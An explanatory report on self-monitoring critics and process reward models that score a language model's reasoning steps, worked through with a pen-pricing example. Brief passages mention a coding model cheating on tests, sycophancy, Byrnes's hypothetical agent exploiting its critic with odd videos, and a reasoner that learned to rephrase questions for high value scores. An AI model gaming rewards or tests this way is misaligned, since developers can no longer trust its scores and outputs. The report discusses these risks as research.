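# Self-monitoring critic modules that score each reasoning step of a language model

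## How a language model reasons in steps, and what a critic would add

A self-monitoring critic is a component that rates each step of a language model's written reasoning and may pass the ratings back to change what the model does next. Large language models now commonly write pages of working before they answer, and a mistake partway through can spoil what follows. Developers already use related tools, mostly separate models that check a finished solution or grade its steps. The proposed critics would instead be part of the system that does the reasoning.

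In this report, the reasoner is the language model that writes the reasoning and the answer. The critic rates the reasoner's steps, and it can be a separate model, a small added network or the reasoner itself. The trace is the full sequence of steps before the answer.

A small problem will serve as the running example. Pens cost $2 for a pack of three. What do 18 pens cost after a 25% discount? Suppose the reasoner writes:

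1. 18 / 3 = 6 packs.
2. 6 × 2 = 12 dollars.
3. 25% of 12 is 4.
4. 12 − 4 = 8, so the pens cost $8.

Step 3 is wrong because 25% of 12 is 3, and the right answer is $9. The subtraction in Step 4 is correct, but it starts from a wrong number.

### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Modern language models do this with the transformer, a network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*.

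A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer first mixes information between tokens, an operation called attention, and then transforms each token's vector separately. Attention is the only operation that makes one token depend on another, as Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) note in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*. Any effect of Step 3 on Step 4 therefore passes through attention.

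For every token, the layer computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ gives a score for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for a token is the average of the values under those weights. A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which leaves each token to draw only on itself and on what came before. A layer runs several of these computations side by side, and each one is an attention head.

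When the reasoner has written "12 − 4 =", attention may place large weights on the tokens 12 and 4, and their value vectors then shape the prediction of 8. The attention formula has no term for whether a token is correct, so it weights a wrong 4 the same way it would weight a correct 3, unless the hidden states already carry some sign of the error.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache (for "key-value") and computes only those of the newest token. This saves much computation but takes up a lot of memory. For Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports 327,680 bytes per token. At that rate, a single sequence of 128,000 tokens takes about 42 GB, more than half the memory of an 80 GB accelerator chip.

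If Step 3 contains an error, deleting its entries from the cache after the model has written Step 4 would not remove all of its influence. Above the first layer, the keys and values of Step 4 come from hidden states that already contain information from Step 3.

### Written reasoning and the spread of errors

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a way of prompting, and developers have since trained models to do it at length without being asked. Writing steps helps because one pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, and so a fixed number of sequential operations, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model can get around this limit by writing down a partial result and conditioning its later computation on it.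 The "12" in Step 2 of the pens problem is one such partial result.

The same mechanism carries mistakes forward. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how often this happens. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, followed the altered number to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but in 64.5% of cases on hard multistep arithmetic. The size of the numerical change made little difference, but its position mattered more. Across all tasks, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning spread in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

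The pens problem is about as hard as GSM8K, so a model like Gemma would often write Step 3 as above and still arrive at $9. A critic's low score for a step therefore reveals little about the answer unless the model's later steps depend on what it wrote. When they do, the critic has to act before those steps build on the error. Jia and Mu tested only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a model with reasoning-specific training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, carried fewer errors forward than the other two.

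Errors elsewhere in the context can also make some models less accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns of a conversation and planted wrong answers in the earlier turns. The more errors the history held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and even models with over 200 billion parameters were susceptible. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context between turns, which would not protect a model from an error within its current trace.

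In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models whole failed solutions and told them to verify each one before trying again. On ten difficult problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 17.5% when it was shown one wrong draft. GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, lost less than one percentage point. Labelling the draft as incorrect generally did not restore accuracy, although some models recovered when their own check had found the draft wrong. The paper did not test single steps, but if they have the same effect as whole drafts, a critic that only adds "this step is wrong" to the text may leave much of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

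*FoE* (2026) describes how this can happen inside one trace. A wrong value stays in the context and later steps reuse it, while apparent corrections change the wording but keep the value. By contrast, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models can detect and repair planted errors within a single answer, unprompted. But the planted errors came from a different language model and may have been easier to spot than a model's own. The same may be true of Jia and Mu's alterations.

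### Where one step ends

A critic that scores steps needs a way to identify where each one begins and ends, and the text rarely makes this clear. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) defines a "thought" as a semantic unit of task resolution. That could be a sentence, a plan or a passage of text, so the definition gives a program little help in finding the boundaries between steps.

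Most developers split a model's reasoning into steps at line breaks. *TRACES* (2026) found no agreed definition of a step in the literature and lists splitting by paragraph as the most common choice. It also lists splitting by token or sentence, having the reasoner write special markers, and asking a model to divide the text. Paragraph breaks are easy to detect but depend on a model's formatting habits. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes that this method becomes unreliable when a model uses single line breaks or few breaks at all, and it accepts a blank line as a boundary only after sentence-ending punctuation. Breaks can also fall in the wrong place. *StepWiser* (2025) gives the example of an explanation in one chunk and its equation in the next, neither of which a judge can assess well alone.

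Other methods set step boundaries in different ways. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) puts a roughly fixed number of tokens in each step, then extends the step to the next new line. *StepWiser* trains the reasoner to mark its own boundaries, with each step meant to be a complete logical leap. This produces fewer steps, which matters because labelling each one takes a lot of work. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), a program first splits the trace at punctuation and line breaks. The language model then decides which of those splits are real boundaries, using one token per decision.

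Where a trace is split into steps affects the scores. If the reasoner had put Steps 3 and 4 on one line, a critic would give the pair one low score, which wouldn't show that the subtraction was sound. If a line break had come after "25% of 12", the critic would have had to score a fragment with nothing to judge. Step scores from two systems that split traces differently are therefore hard to compare, even on the same trace. Direct tests of segmentation methods are scarce, according to *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025). The paper defends splitting at paragraph breaks partly by citing PRM800K, a large collection of human ratings of steps in mathematics solutions, which also separated steps by line.

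### Scoring answers and scoring steps

A reward is a number that stands for how good an output is. During training, an algorithm adjusts the reasoner so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Rewards can also be used to rank outputs from a reasoner that is no longer learning. A reward may come from a person, a program that compares the answer with an answer key, or another model.

Outcome scoring gives one number to a finished solution. A program that compares the pens trace's answer, $8, with the correct answer, $9, would give the trace a zero. This is easy wherever the correct answer is on file, but the score is available only once the trace is complete, and it does not locate the mistake. A solution with bad reasoning can also get a good outcome score. If the reasoner had made another mistake in Step 4 and written 12 − 4 = 9, the two errors would have cancelled and the solution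 would have earned full marks. Nwadike and colleagues make the related argument that final-answer accuracy is weak evidence of reasoning, since a model can also reach a correct answer by recall or by a shortcut.

Step scoring gives each step a number. Steps 1 and 2 would score high and Step 3 low, and the low score would be available before the reasoner wrote Step 4. The right score for Step 4 depends on whether the number measures the step's correctness, the chance of a right answer from that point on, or the change in that chance. A person or a program also has to judge every step. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks where the subject allows them, such as redoing the arithmetic, and treat judgement against a rubric as weaker evidence. Many systems use a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score each step.

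### What defines a critic

Three choices define a critic: what it reads, what its score means and where the score goes.

A critic may read the text of the trace, the reasoner's hidden states, or the probabilities that the reasoner assigned to its tokens. When a company keeps a model's internals private, outsiders can use only the text. Hidden states may hold information that does not appear in the text, but a critic that reads them has to be built for one particular network.

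A score of 0.2 on Step 3 could be an estimate that the step is probably false, or that the reasoner will probably go on to fail. The first can be true without the second, since a capable reasoner may recover from a false step.

Critics differ most in how their scores are used. A person can read the score later in a log, or a program can use it to pick the best of several solutions. The score can also control how much more the reasoner computes, alter its attention, determine what stays in the KV cache, or serve as a reward in training.

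Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided human memory into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which supervises it. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, continues or stops a process. In these terms, the reasoner is the object level and the critic is the meta-level. If the critic's scores are only logged, it matches what Nelson and Narens called a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about the system but no control over it.

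Accurate monitoring does not guarantee control over a model's behaviour. Jia and Mu trained probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, to predict whether Gemma would follow an altered step, and the best probe matched 86% of the labels. They then tried to change the behaviour by adding a probe's direction to the model's activations, but this had no reliable effect across 11,556 generations. A stronger version with eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where an error had spread.

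Conversely, monitoring can control behavior even when it is inaccurate. Nelson and Narens reported an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items. Their overconfidence led them to stop studying too early. A critic that scores steps too highly could likewise make a language model stop reasoning too early.

Oh and Gobet (2025) applied this framework to language models in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*. They argue that current systems generate and then verify, but lack a monitoring stage that would judge a problem's difficulty and choose a strategy before the first step. The paper presents algorithms for this stage but reports no experiments.

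## Proposals for a built-in critic

Proposals for critics that change how a system thinks are older than today's language models. Early ones came from theories of the mind, and more recent ones add a monitoring component to a language model or a group of models. Few score individual reasoning steps, and only one includes a benchmark result.

### Critics in theories of the mind

*Thinking* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine* (2006), describes a mind made up of Critics and Selectors. A Critic recognises a type of problem and switches on a "Way to Think" that suits it. If a problem seems familiar, the mind tries an analogy. If it seems too difficult, the mind divides it into parts, and if nothing works, it asks another person for help.

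Minsky's Critics produce a diagnosis instead of a score. In the pens problem, a score of 0.2 for Step 3 would show only that something may be wrong. A Critic like Minsky's might detect an arithmetic error and have the reasoner redo the calculation. Another might detect repeated attempts at the same approach and switch the reasoner to a different one.

Several Critics may respond at once. Minsky lists simple ways to choose between them, such as taking the one with the most specific advice, but expects these to fail in complex situations. Higher-level Critics therefore monitor the others. If too many lower-level Critics respond, a higher-level one prompts a more detailed description of the problem, and after a series of failures it activates a different set of Critics. Minsky also suggests that people looking for a new idea have to switch off enough of their usual Critics to avoid rejecting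 too many possibilities.

After solving a hard problem, a person can form a new Critic that recognises that type of problem and link it to the strategy that worked. Minsky argues that people learn more when they credit the early choice that led to that strategy, and not just the last step before the answer. The chapter explains the model through everyday examples and reports no experiments.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, gives the critic a more precise job. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was describing an agent that acts in the world, such as a robot. An actor module proposes actions, and a world model predicts the states they would lead to. A cost module then gives each state a number, its energy:

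energy = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate

The intrinsic cost is a fixed measure of immediate discomfort, such as pain or hunger. The critic estimates future intrinsic cost and learns from a memory of past states and the costs that followed them. The actor searches for the actions with the lowest energy, so the critic's estimates shape the plan before the agent acts.

A separate module, the configurator, prepares the others for each task by adjusting their parameters and attention circuits. A single critic that both scored a language model's steps and altered its attention would combine the roles of LeCun's critic and configurator. The paper sets out a vision and has no experiments. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a summary published four months earlier, listed exactly how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the details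 still to be defined. The full paper outlines how the critic would learn.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) criticises the proposal but shares many of its assumptions. He has also developed a model of the human brain in which a Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, produces one thought after another. Hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors each predict something about a thought's consequences. For the thought "I'm going to eat candy", one might predict a sweet taste. A mostly innate part of the brain, the Steering Subsystem, combines these predictions with signals such as pain and hunger and judges the thought good or bad. Good thoughts persist and can guide action, while bad ones are replaced. The Steering Subsystem also sends back signals that the Assessors use to improve their predictions.

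This model is the closest of the three to a critic that scores reasoning steps. The Assessors draw on the generator's internal activity as well as its output, much as a critic might read a language model's hidden states. A poor rating can remove a thought before others build on it, which in the pens problem would mean dropping Step 3 before writing Step 4. But the rating reflects whether a thought is good for the person rather than whether it is true. The model is also a hypothesis about brains, which Byrnes does not present as the consensus in neuroscience.

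### Adding a signal inside the transformer

A transformer could carry a comparable signal in an extra vector, Eₜ. In one untested design, this modulation vector does some of what emotions do for people, such as setting priorities and directing attention, with no claim that the model feels anything. Three equations describe it:

Eₜ₊₁ = f(Eₜ, xₜ, Lₜ, δₜ)

Aₜ = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + g(Eₜ))

yₜ = Transformer(xₜ, Eₜ)

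Here xₜ is the input at time t and yₜ is the output. Lₜ is the loss, which measures how badly the model does its task, and δₜ is a feedback signal such as prediction error. The first equation updates the vector. The second computes the attention weights as usual, except that a new term, g(Eₜ), shifts the scores before the softmax. The third makes the output depend on the vector as well as the input. The model learns to update and use the vector while it learns its main task.

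For example, if the attention scores are 2, 1 and 0, adding −2 to the first changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If the first score belonged to the wrong 4 from Step 3, the model would draw on that 4 much less.

The equations leave out how the vector would pick the right token. Adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The function g therefore has to produce a different number for each earlier token, and the design does not specify how g would do this from a fixed-length vector as the text grows.

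Another difficulty is calculating the loss. During training, a program can compare the model's output with the right answer, but no right answer is available when the model is in use. A critic's step scores could replace the loss and the feedback signal, though the design does not include such a critic. Wrong feedback could also cause the vector to strengthen the model's existing biases.

A different design adds a small module that runs while the model is still reading the prompt. It would estimate how complex, ambiguous and unfamiliar the task is, how far ahead the model has to plan and whether it will need tools. The main model would receive these estimates as a vector and learn during training how to use them. This is meant to help it spend less computation on easy questions and more on hard ones.

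This module would rate the task as a whole rather than each step. It could rate the pens problem as easy, but it would not detect the error in Step 3. Such an error might be more likely to go uncorrected if the model skipped its checks on tasks rated easy. The module could update its assessment as the model works, but the design does not yet include a training objective or an experiment.

### The metacognitive state vector

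Sethi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?*, propose a more detailed set of ratings for a group of language models working together. Their metacognitive state vector has five parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

- **Emotional response:** the strength of several emotions, for example as measured by a model that detects emotion in text.
- **Correctness evaluation:** logical consistency, factual accuracy and fit with the context.
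- **Experiential matching:** similarity to stored knowledge and to earlier responses.
- **Conflicting information:** contradictions within a response, between sources or over time.
- **Problem importance:** the possible consequences, urgency and scope of the problem.

Each part is a weighted sum. Correctness evaluation, for example, is

CE = α₁F₁(logical consistency) + α₂F₂(factual accuracy) + α₃F₃(contextual appropriateness)

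where the weights α add up to one. The paper does not define the function that measures factual accuracy, which is the hardest part of the calculation.

The vector determines how much work the group of models does. The fast route, System 1, uses a small model or several models answering in parallel. The slow route, System 2, has models work in sequence and refine the answer. High scores for conflict or importance favour the slow route. The names come from a theory in psychology that distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking.

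The vector also determines which model acts as expert, critic or evaluator. In a worked example, a model acting as critic has scores of 20 for emotion, 30 for correctness, 70 for experience, 50 for importance and 80 for conflict. With weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, its score for becoming an expert is 47. A softmax then compares this with its scores for other roles. Because the scale is so wide, a role scoring 52 would be chosen over one scoring 47 more than 99% of the time, so the weights matter a great deal. Sethi and colleagues say that developers could learn the weights or have experts set them. They report no experiments. They describe the system as a way to allocate computation and do not claim that it shows human-like metacognition.

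The first working version replaces most of these formulas with self-reports. Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu describe it in *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation* (2026). Instances of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, read a query and rate themselves on the five dimensions. A program averages the ratings and compares them with thresholds to choose the fast or slow route. On the slow route, models can take turns as expert, critic, evaluator and synthesiser, each building on the earlier output.

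The demonstration covers three queries. "What is the capital of California?" took the fast route, while questions about how the fast Fourier transform works and whether people use 10% of their brains took the slow one. These choices look sensible, but Courchaine and colleagues did not measure whether the slow route improved the answers.

Self-reports also give overconfident models more influence. For the slow route, the program weights each model's ratings by that model's self-reported correctness score. If three models rated their correctness at 30, 90 and 25, the second would have 62% of the weight, whether or not it was right. Neither version of the system scores the steps within an answer.

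### Monitor-Generate-Verify

In Monitor-Generate-Verify, Oh and Gobet also have the model assess a problem before it starts, but the assessment changes after each attempt. They added this stage because models that begin with a poor approach seldom recover, which lowers accuracy by roughly 20%. One of their algorithms follows psychologist John Flavell's 1979 theory of metacognition.

In the monitoring stage, the model retrieves stored knowledge about itself, the task and possible strategies, and estimates the difficulty. It then picks a strategy and applies it. In the verification stage, it evaluates the result and updates its stored knowledge. The model repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal. Oh and Gobet note that Flavell's theory lacks a working memory to carry information between cycles. Without one, the model cannot recognise repeated failures as a sign that it should give up.

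Oh (2025), in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, built a version of this cycle using prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model. The model first rates the problem's difficulty, d, between 0 and 1. The program uses the rating to set two limits:

token budget = 400 + 400d

temperature = 0.3 + 0.2d

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. If the model rated the pens problem at 0.2, it would get 480 tokens and a temperature of 0.34. The model also chooses one of 20 problem-solving strategies.

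After writing a solution, the model scores it from 0 to 1 on coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. The program stops when the average reaches 0.85, or after three attempts. Averaging can hide an error. Consistency covers the accuracy of the calculations, but if the model gave the pens solution 0.5 for consistency and 1 for everything else, the average would be 0.875 and the program would accept $8 as the answer.

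Oh compared the system with two existing methods on 659 problems from GSM8K. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. In Self-Verification, the model writes several answers and checks each by trying to work back from it to the facts in the question.

| Method | Accuracy | Average time per problem | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor-Generate-Verify | 75.42% | 9.60 seconds | 1.3 |
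| Self-Refine | 68.44% | 6.98 seconds | 2.0 |
| Self-Verification | 67.07% | 7.52 seconds | 1.2 |

The system solved 46 more problems than Self-Refine, a difference probably too large to be explained by the random choice of questions. But Oh ran the test once, with one small model and one type of problem. The test also does not isolate the effect of monitoring, because the system had a list of 20 strategies that the other two methods lacked. The list came from earlier work in which GPT-4 labelled the skills that GSM8K problems require. Oh does not report a run with the strategies but without the difficulty rating, which would show how much the rating contributes.

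The verification stage may be the weakest part. Oh calls self-verification "fundamentally unreliable" and suggests having a much larger model or an external program do it. A model's stated confidence also tends to be less informative than the probabilities it assigns to its tokens. When an attempt fails, the input to the next one includes the earlier reasoning along with the criticism. Given what Cheng and colleagues found about wrong drafts, including that reasoning could make the second attempt worse.

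### What better self-monitoring might achieve

Language models can state wrong answers with confidence and follow a bad line of reasoning without checking it. Habits such as double-checking important results, or stopping when they notice they are going in circles, help people avoid this. Many of these habits are automatic and people rarely write them down, so models may have had little chance to learn them from text. If so, better metacognition could remove many errors.

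A built-in critic could also help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Developers plan to use AI in alignment research, where a convincing but wrong argument could mislead them, and a model that caught more of its own mistakes would be safer to use for this work. A critic might also make a model's behaviour more consistent. In a coding model, for example, it might detect that cheating on a test would go against the model's instructions and most of its training.

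Self-monitoring would not give a model good values, and a model with bad goals might pursue them more consistently. Self-monitoring would also make models more capable, which brings its own risks.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a harder case. It comes largely from training that rewards answers people like, so more checking would not catch it. Better metacognition might therefore improve code, where tests expose mistakes, much more than conversation. The incentive to please may matter less as companies use models for work that depends on correct answers, but some of it would survive because developers will probably keep training models for conversation too. A critic that learned from the same human approval could pick up the same bias and give flattering steps high scores.

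### What the designs leave open

The designs differ in what they rate and in what would teach them to rate it well.

| Design | What it rates | What it learns from | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky's Critics | Types of problem | Past successes and failures | None |
| LeCun's critic | States of the world | Costs that followed past states | None |
| Byrnes's Thought Assessors | Thoughts | Signals from the Steering Subsystem | None in an AI system |
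| Modulation vector | Not specified | Loss and feedback | None |
| Task-assessment module | The task | Not specified | None |
| Metacognitive state vector | Queries and responses | Not specified | Three example queries |
| Monitor-Generate-Verify | Difficulty and whole solutions | No training in the tested version | 659 GSM8K problems |

A critic for reasoning steps needs a training target and a source of correct values for that target. LeCun's critic has a clear target, the future intrinsic cost, but Byrnes objects that LeCun only briefly suggests what the intrinsic cost would contain.

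One proposal is that the agent should find it rewarding to see joy in people nearby. Byrnes imagines human workers labelling video frames for joy and similar signs, and a model learning to predict their labels. The agent might then discover that videos with certain odd textures score higher than real happy people, and start making such videos. The critic could also err in situations unlike those it learned from. Planning makes this worse because the actor searches for plans with unusually low predicted cost, and some plans look good only because the critic is wrong about them.

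Step scores could fail in the same way. If the reasoner wrote 50 versions of Step 3 and kept the one with the highest score, it might keep a wrong version that the critic overrated. A program can catch some of these errors in arithmetic by checking a calculation such as 25% of 12, but it can rarely check a step in a legal or historical argument.

Even an accurate score helps only if the reasoner responds to it well. The modulation vector and the task-assessment module both depend on the main model learning to use the signal, and the model might learn to ignore it instead. Jia and Mu's probes likewise predicted a model's behaviour well but gave little control over it. Fixed rules, such as Oh's token budget, guarantee that a rating has some effect, but a larger budget will not by itself correct a wrong percentage.

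Minsky's model goes furthest on this point. Each Critic leads to a particular remedy, and higher-level Critics can replace those that keep failing. A language model with such a system would still need a way to recognise failure without being given the right answer.

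## What a step score can measure

A critic's score for a step can estimate any of four quantities:

- **Step correctness:** whether the step is true and follows from what came before it.
- **Value:** the probability that the reasoner reaches the right answer if it continues from this point. If sₜ stands for the problem plus the first t steps, the value is V(sₜ).
- **Progress:** the change in value that the step brings about, V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁).
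- **Causal importance:** how much the outcome would change if the reasoner had left the step out or written something else in its place.

The table gives invented values for the pens problem, for a reasoner that solves it 70% of the time.

| Step | Correct? | Value afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.70 | |
| 1. 18 / 3 = 6 packs | Yes | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 2. 6 × 2 = 12 dollars | Yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
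| 3. 25% of 12 is 4 | No | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 4. 12 − 4 = 8, so the pens cost $8 | Valid subtraction from a false premise | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The value after Step 4 is above zero because the reasoner might still check its work and change the answer. If it had added after Step 2 that 18 is an even number, the remark would be correct but would leave the value at 0.90, so its progress would be zero. A critic that scores only correctness would give full marks to every such remark, no matter how many the reasoner added.

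### Correctness after the first mistake

Step 4 is hard to classify. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. Step 4 follows from Step 3, but the pens do not cost $8, so the step would count as an error. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) separately classifies such a step as an accumulation error, which is valid in isolation but rests on a wrong premise. A native error, like Step 3, is wrong in itself. The distinction matters for repairs because redoing the subtraction in Step 4 would give 8 again.

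Many developers avoid the problem by looking only for the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the trace up to each step instead of the step alone, so every label after the first error is also an error. The pens trace would get the labels 0, 0, 1, 1. Even if the reasoner later corrected Step 3 and reached $9, the error label would continue to the end, so this method suits short solutions better than long traces in which the reasoner often corrects itself.

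The name "process reward model" can refer to critics that estimate different quantities. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it for models that judge correctness, but notes that other work uses it for models that estimate value.

### Estimating value with rollouts

Developers estimate value by having a model continue the trace several times from the same point. If K of N continuations reach the right answer, the estimate is K/N. This method requires knowing the right answer, so it can supply labels for training a critic but cannot replace the critic on a problem whose answer is unknown.

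The estimate is noisy. If the true value is p, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With p = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error is about 0.18, so an estimate of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be unusual. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts.

Progress is harder to estimate because it is the difference between two noisy estimates. With eight rollouts before and after Step 1, the standard error of its progress is about 0.22, more than twice the true progress of 0.10. The fall of 0.70 at Step 3 would stand out, since its standard error is about 0.18. A few rollouts can therefore detect a very harmful step but not a modestly useful one. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that reliably detecting a change of 0.1 from a value of 0.5 would take about 392 rollouts at each point.

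*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two main ways to turn rollouts into labels. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. A hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a step can be labeled 1 even when most of its rollouts fail. After Step 3, where the value is 0.20, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, so a hard label would usually mark this wrong step as correct.

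Soft labels have a different weakness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a critic trained to match K/N exactly may learn the sampling noise. It recommends training on the counts K and N, because 40 successes in 80 rollouts are much stronger evidence for a value of 0.5 than 4 in 8.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a method that saves compute by avoiding extra rollouts. Developers copy the final result onto every step, and the critic learns the average over many traces. In the pens trace, Steps 1 and 2 would get the same zero as Step 3, even though they are sound. The estimates are less accurate, so the paper's own system trains on two labels for each step, one for its correctness and one for its value, estimated from rollouts.

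### Value depends on who continues

A step's value depends on the model that continues from it. *SCAN* (2025) points out that rollout labels measure the ability of the model writing the continuations. A weak model may fail after a correct step, and a strong model may succeed after a wrong one.

Gemma rarely reached a wrong answer from Jia and Mu's altered steps on grade-school problems. For a model like that, the value after Step 3 might be close to 0.95 instead of 0.20, and a critic that scored value would give a high score to a plainly false step.

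The chance of recovery also varies with the error and its position, so no simple rule converts a correctness score into a value. The evidence on position is conflicting. Jia and Mu found that early errors spread more often than late ones. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number reduced accuracy by about 60% wherever it appeared, while a wrong operator, such as a plus for a minus, reduced it more when it came late (81%) than early (70%). *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found a substantial drop in accuracy when the answer in a model's first step was off by as little as 1.

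Training a critic on one quantity can make it worse at estimating the other. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared critics trained on three kinds of step label. The critic trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100 at locating the first wrong step in a solution, compared with 46.5 for one trained on another language model's judgements and 40.1 for one trained on rollouts. The order reversed when the critics picked the best of eight solutions, with accuracies of 64.9%, 65.3% and 65.9% respectively.

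The reversal is less solid than it looks, because the second set of results spans only one percentage point and majority voting, which needs no critic, scored 66.2%, higher than all three. The gap in locating errors is more convincing because the rollout labels and the language model's judgements covered the same solutions, so the difference between 40.1 and 46.5 comes from the labels.

### Scoring progress

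In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed training critics to predict progress, meaning how much a step changes the probability of reaching a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, this change is called the "advantage", so they call such a critic a process advantage verifier.

The argument starts from a search that extends several partial solutions and keeps the most promising. Suppose a step in one partial solution lowers its chance of success by 0.05, while a step in another raises its chance by 0.20. If the first solution began with a much higher chance, it still has the higher value after its bad step. A search that ranks by value would keep it and could discard the solution that was improving.

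Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second model, the prover, which continues the trace in place of the reasoner. If a reasoner nearly always fails on a problem, its value is close to zero at every step, and so is its progress. Progress measured with a somewhat better prover can still distinguish good steps from bad ones.

A prover can also be too strong. Consider one that makes K attempts with the reasoner and succeeds if any of them is right. Where the reasoner's value is V, the prover's is

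1 − (1 − V)ᴷ

With K = 4, the prover's value in the pens problem falls from almost 1 to 0.59 at Step 3, which is a clear signal. With K = 32, it falls by less than 0.001, because the prover almost always recovers in at least one of 32 attempts. In the experiments, K = 4 generally worked best for search. A 27-billion-parameter reasoner also gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size.

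The search combines the reasoner's value with the prover's progress:

score = V(sₜ) + α[Vₚ(sₜ) − Vₚ(sₜ₋₁)]

Here Vₚ is the prover's value and α sets the weight on progress. On competition mathematics, with Google's Gemma models as reasoners, this search was more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as using an outcome reward model to choose among finished solutions. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of progress, because the methods also differ in whether they score steps or whole solutions. But Setlur and colleagues also report an eightfold gain in efficiency over a search guided by value alone, which suggests that progress itself helped. Developers still use the method as a baseline, for example in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026).

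Setlur and colleagues reject correctness as the target because a reasoner may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on the way to a solution. Their choice makes sense if the only aim is a right final answer, but it is a drawback for someone who uses the scores to decide which steps to trust, because a high score no longer means that a step is true.

Scoring steps by value can reward steps that make no progress. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a reasoner with the value that a strong prover assigned to its steps, the reasoner learned only to rephrase the question. These steps scored highly because the prover could solve the problem from there.

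### Causal importance

Progress compares a step with the average of all the steps the reasoner might have written at that point, including the step itself. Causal importance compares it only with the alternatives, and the two measures can differ greatly.

Suppose that after Step 2 the reasoner correctly writes "25% of 12 is 3" seven times out of eight and then always succeeds. Otherwise, it writes the wrong Step 3, which has a value of 0.20. The value after Step 2 is then 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.20 = 0.90, as in the table. The correct step makes progress of only 0.10, but the chance of success is 0.80 higher after it than after the wrong step.

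Du and colleagues prove the general relationship:

importance = progress / (1 − π)

where π is the probability that the reasoner writes the step. In the example, 0.10 / (1 − 7/8) = 0.80. A step that the reasoner is almost certain to write can be essential and still earn almost no progress. A critic that discarded steps with low progress might therefore discard some that the answer depends on.

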